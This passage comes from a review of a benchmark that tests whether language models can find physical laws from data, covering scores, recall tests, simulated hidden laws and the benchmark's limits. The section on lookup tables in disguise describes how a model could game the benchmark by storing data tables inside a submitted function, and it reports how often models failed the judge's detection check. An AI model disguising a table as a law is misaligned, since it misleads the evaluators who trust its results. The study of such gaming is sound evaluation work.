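One problem concerns how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons of different energies. The best-fitting formula included a resonance, an energy at which capture peaks sharply, that does not appear in the data, and it failed the validity checks. A measure of fit cannot penalise an invented peak that falls between the test points. Resonances are sensible to look for here, since gold has a strong one at 4.9 electronvolts, which physicists use to calibrate other measurements, according to *Neutron-induced cross sections* (2019).

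The opposite can happen too. In another problem, the target is a ratio that shows how the proton's electric charge distribution departs from a standard approximation. It depends on Q², the square of the momentum transferred when an electron bounces off the proton. The training table has 37 rows, with Q² up to 1.83, and the test data run from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried several forms, which all fitted the training data about equally well. With x for Q², five of them gave these predictions:

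| Formula | At x = 1.83 | At x = 5.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / (1 + ax + bx² + cx³) | 0.840 | 0.088 |
| (1 + ax) / (1 + bx + cx² + dx³) | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 1 − ax / (1 + bx + cx²) | 0.840 | 1.024 |
| exp(−ax − bx²) | 0.861 | 0.526 |
| (r + (1 − r)exp(−ax)) / (1 + bx + cx²) | 0.848 | 0.339 |

The formula that predicts 1.024 has a worse fault. With its fitted constants, it goes to infinity near x = 2.35, where the denominator reaches zero. GPT-5.4-mini checked its candidates only at 0, 1.83 and 5.85, which could not reveal the problem. It submitted the last formula in the table, which scored 0.436 for fit and full marks for validity. That was the third-best fit of the 14 models, eight of which scored 0. The training data don't determine which curve is right, and the validity requirements evidently don't either.

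### The Keeling curve and the crystals

GPT-5.5's results on two problems show that success in one setting does not always carry over to the other. One is the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. On the real data, GPT-5.5 submitted a cubic trend with three repeating yearly waves. Its fit score was 0.78, well above that of the best published formula, a 12-constant one from the US agency NOAA.

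In the simulator, the hidden law for the concentration c in year t was an exponential:

c = A + B exp(k(t − T₀))

GPT-5.5 ran seven rounds of experiments and fitted both an exponential and a quadratic. It then submitted the quadratic,

c = 369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x²

where x is the number of years since 2000. It scored 0.25 for structure, because it had found only the trend.

The mistake is understandable because an exponential with suitable constants stays within about 1.3 parts per million of this quadratic from 1958 to 2026. The noise was probably larger than that, since the hidden law leaves out the yearly cycle, which would have become part of the noise. But the two formulas differ outside that period. In the quadratic, carbon dioxide falls until about 1932 and then rises, whereas the exponential levels off going back in time.

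On the optical problem the result was reversed. The task is to find how the refractive index n of a crystal depends on the wavelength λ of light, with one form for 14 crystals. The simulator's hidden law was

n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ²

GPT-5.5 collected 158 measurements. It first tried power series in 1/λ², then a formula with the term B/(λ² − C), and finally added a Dλ² term, which reduced the largest error to about 0.0001. It submitted that formula and received the full score for structure. On the real data for the same problem, it submitted a power series and scored 0.21 for fit, well below the best published formula.

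Each model had only one run per problem in each setting, so chance may have contributed to both reversals. The instructions also differed, with models told to make the best predictions in one setting and to find the mechanism in the other. Still, the pattern extends beyond these two cases. Across models, average fit and average structure score have a correlation of 0.83, while across GPT-6's own tasks the correlation between fit and structure is just 0.06. Part of the reason must be that the fit score is relative to the published formula. A poor formula makes a high fit score easy to get, but doesn't affect how hard the simulator's extra term is to find.

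### Eleven formulas that every model knew

Huang and colleagues also gave the models their cold-recall test, which provides no data. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44.1% of the best published formulas. All 14 models recalled the formula in 11 tasks, some but not all models recalled it in 61, and no model recalled it in the remaining 46.

These tiers predict how often a model will find the published part of a hidden law, but not how often it will find the rest:

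| Tasks | Number | Published form recovered | Full hidden law recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula recalled by all models | 11 | 92% | 12–13% |
| Formula recalled by no model | 46 | 61% | 12–13% |

The Beer–Lambert law is a good example. It says that the light a solution absorbs is proportional to its concentration c and to the length l of the light's path:

A = εcl

Here A is the absorbance and ε is a constant for the dissolved substance. The hidden law adds a deviation term, ε_dev cᵖ, whose exponent p the model has to find. All nine models in the study's first version recovered the textbook law, but none recovered the added term. The weaker models left it out, and the stronger ones included it but fixed p at 2.

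Many chemists would try a squared term first, and the data may give little reason to reject it. Suppose that p is 1.7 and the path length is fixed. Between c = 0 and c = 1, the mixture 0.23c + 0.77c² stays within about 0.012 of c^1.7, and the model can include the 0.23c in its main term. If the deviation is a tenth of the absorbance, the remaining error is about a thousandth of the absorbance. Finding the exponent therefore requires precise measurements, and remembering a law does not help.

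The equal rates of full recovery look like strong evidence that memory doesn't help with new structure. They also mean that, once a model had the published form, it found the full law about one time in seven on the familiar tasks and one time in five on the unfamiliar ones. Models may stop looking sooner when they recognise a law, but 11 tasks are too few to establish this, and the additions may have been harder to detect in those tasks.

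The 61% gives more support to the view that models can infer laws from data. No model could reliably write those published forms beforehand, but the models found them most of the time with experiments. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the recall test is stricter about a formula's form than a structure score of 0.5, and its three-out-of-five rule misses formulas that a model writes only occasionally.

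On the real data, models beat the best published formula more often when they could not recall it. In the study's first version, GPT-5.5 did so on 21% of the tasks with universally known formulas and on 54% of those with formulas that no model knew. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model tends to write down a famous law and tie with it, but has to work from the data when the problem is unfamiliar. A simpler explanation is that famous formulas are harder to beat, which is partly why they became famous. Huang and colleagues allow for this when they describe the published formulas in the unfamiliar group as weaker.

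A model's failure to recall a formula also does not show that it lacks relevant knowledge. One of GPT-5.5's best results, a fit of 0.79, was on predicting the temperature at which the two strands of a piece of DNA separate. No model could recall the published formula. GPT-5.5 built its own from the contributions of neighbouring pairs of bases, an approach that biochemists have used for decades and that its training data surely covered.

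### Lookup tables in disguise

Models submit their formulas as Python functions, which makes cheating possible. A function could store all 37 rows of the proton table and interpolate between them. It would take in Q² and return a number, as a formula does, and it might predict very well on test points within the table's range without containing any law.

To catch this, the judge also checks every submission on the real data for long lists of numbers, tables indexed by the input, averages copied from the data, separate profiles for each group, and more constants than the task allows. A submission that fails this check gets 0 for validity.

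The share of tasks on which a model failed the check ranged from zero for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash to 9.3% (11 of 118) for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-6 failed it on one task (0.8%), Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.5% of tasks and Kimi K3 on 6.8%. The true rates may be higher, since the judge may have missed some cases. A failure also doesn't show intent, because a model that merely uses too many constants fails in the same way as one that hides a table.

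The penalty applies only to validity, so a disguised table keeps its fit score and may be included in the published fit averages. This probably has little effect on the rankings. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash could gain at most 9.3 points from such tables, and a genuine formula would usually have scored some of those points anyway.

Honest submissions can also be hard to classify as either laws or flexible curves. GPT-5.5's winning formula for the real Keeling curve has ten constants, four for the cubic trend and six for the yearly waves. That is within the limit of 12 and fewer than NOAA's formula has, but neither formula explains why carbon dioxide is rising.

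### Better drafts than final answers

During a run, a model tries many formulas before it submits one. Huang and colleagues also scored these drafts and found that weaker models had produced formulas as good as those of the leading models but had submitted worse ones.

The researchers studied the problem further with GPT-5.4-mini, which produced 20 formulas for each of the 118 real-data problems. For each problem, the model picked a winner from each of four groups of five formulas, then an overall winner from those four. It had access to the training data and the code but not the test scores. The researchers also worked out what a perfect selector with access to the test scores would have chosen. Going from five candidates to 20 raised the perfect selector's fit by 4.5 points and its validity by 5.3, while GPT-5.4-mini's choices improved by less than two points on either measure.

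The perfect selector is an unfair standard because it takes the highest of 20 test scores, which reflects luck as well as quality. The best-of-30 curves in SRBench's 2025 revision have the same flaw. In cases like the proton problem, the training data also contain nothing that would let a selector identify the best candidate. No model could therefore close the whole gap between drafts and final answers.

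A comparison with random choice avoids this objection. In 60% of the groups of five, another candidate beat the winner on fit or validity and at least matched it on the other. On average, about two of the 20 candidates were not beaten in this way. Random choice would have picked one of them in 9.6% of tasks (about 11), and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 12.7% (about 15). By this measure, the model was hardly better than chance at judging its own formulas. Whether GPT-6 chooses any better is unknown, because the tournament involved only one small model.

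### How far to trust the scores

Two of the three scores depend on GPT-5.4-mini as judge. Huang and colleagues checked it against five experts on 135 submissions for each score, as they did with the recall judge. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for structure, about the same as between pairs of experts. But the structure figure gives partial credit for near misses. The judge chose the experts' exact level in only two-thirds of cases, and was almost always within one level in the rest. This matters for GPT-6's 42%, which depends on how the judge separates 0.75 from 1. The sample came from nine models, apparently those in the study's first version, so it would not have included GPT-6.

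The judge is an OpenAI model, and an OpenAI model came first on every score. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since GPT-5.4-mini, also from OpenAI, came second to last on fit, validity and structure.

The benchmark gives every model the target and the inputs, with their units and ranges, so the model never has to work out which quantities matter. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* shows how much harder the task can be without that information. GPT-6 Astra made a full discovery in 16.7% of cases, and the other 11 models made none. Those results also reflect a stricter standard, because a full discovery required supporting evidence as well as a correct law. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of cases but never supported it adequately.

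SciLaws-Bench may also underrate the models because Huang and colleagues ran all those with adjustable reasoning at medium effort. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show each model's best performance. The set-up seems to have suited some models badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored ten points below GPT-5.5 on both fit and structure.

The most serious gap is that SciLaws-Bench does not compare language models with classical symbolic regression. Huang and colleagues say they left it out because such methods work only from tables of numbers, while their benchmark tests whether a model can combine data with scientific context. But that limitation is a reason to include these methods, because on LSR-Synth a fixed list of terms with no scientific knowledge beat the language models, which only a direct comparison could reveal. PySR could use the same tables as the models in the real-data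 setting, and its formulas could go through the same validity checks.

The simulator, like NewtonBench, lacks a baseline search that starts from the published formula and changes it step by step. Such a search might find many of the hidden additions, because language models invented them and a judge favoured simple ones. A model similar to those that invented the additions might also guess them without learning much from its experiments.
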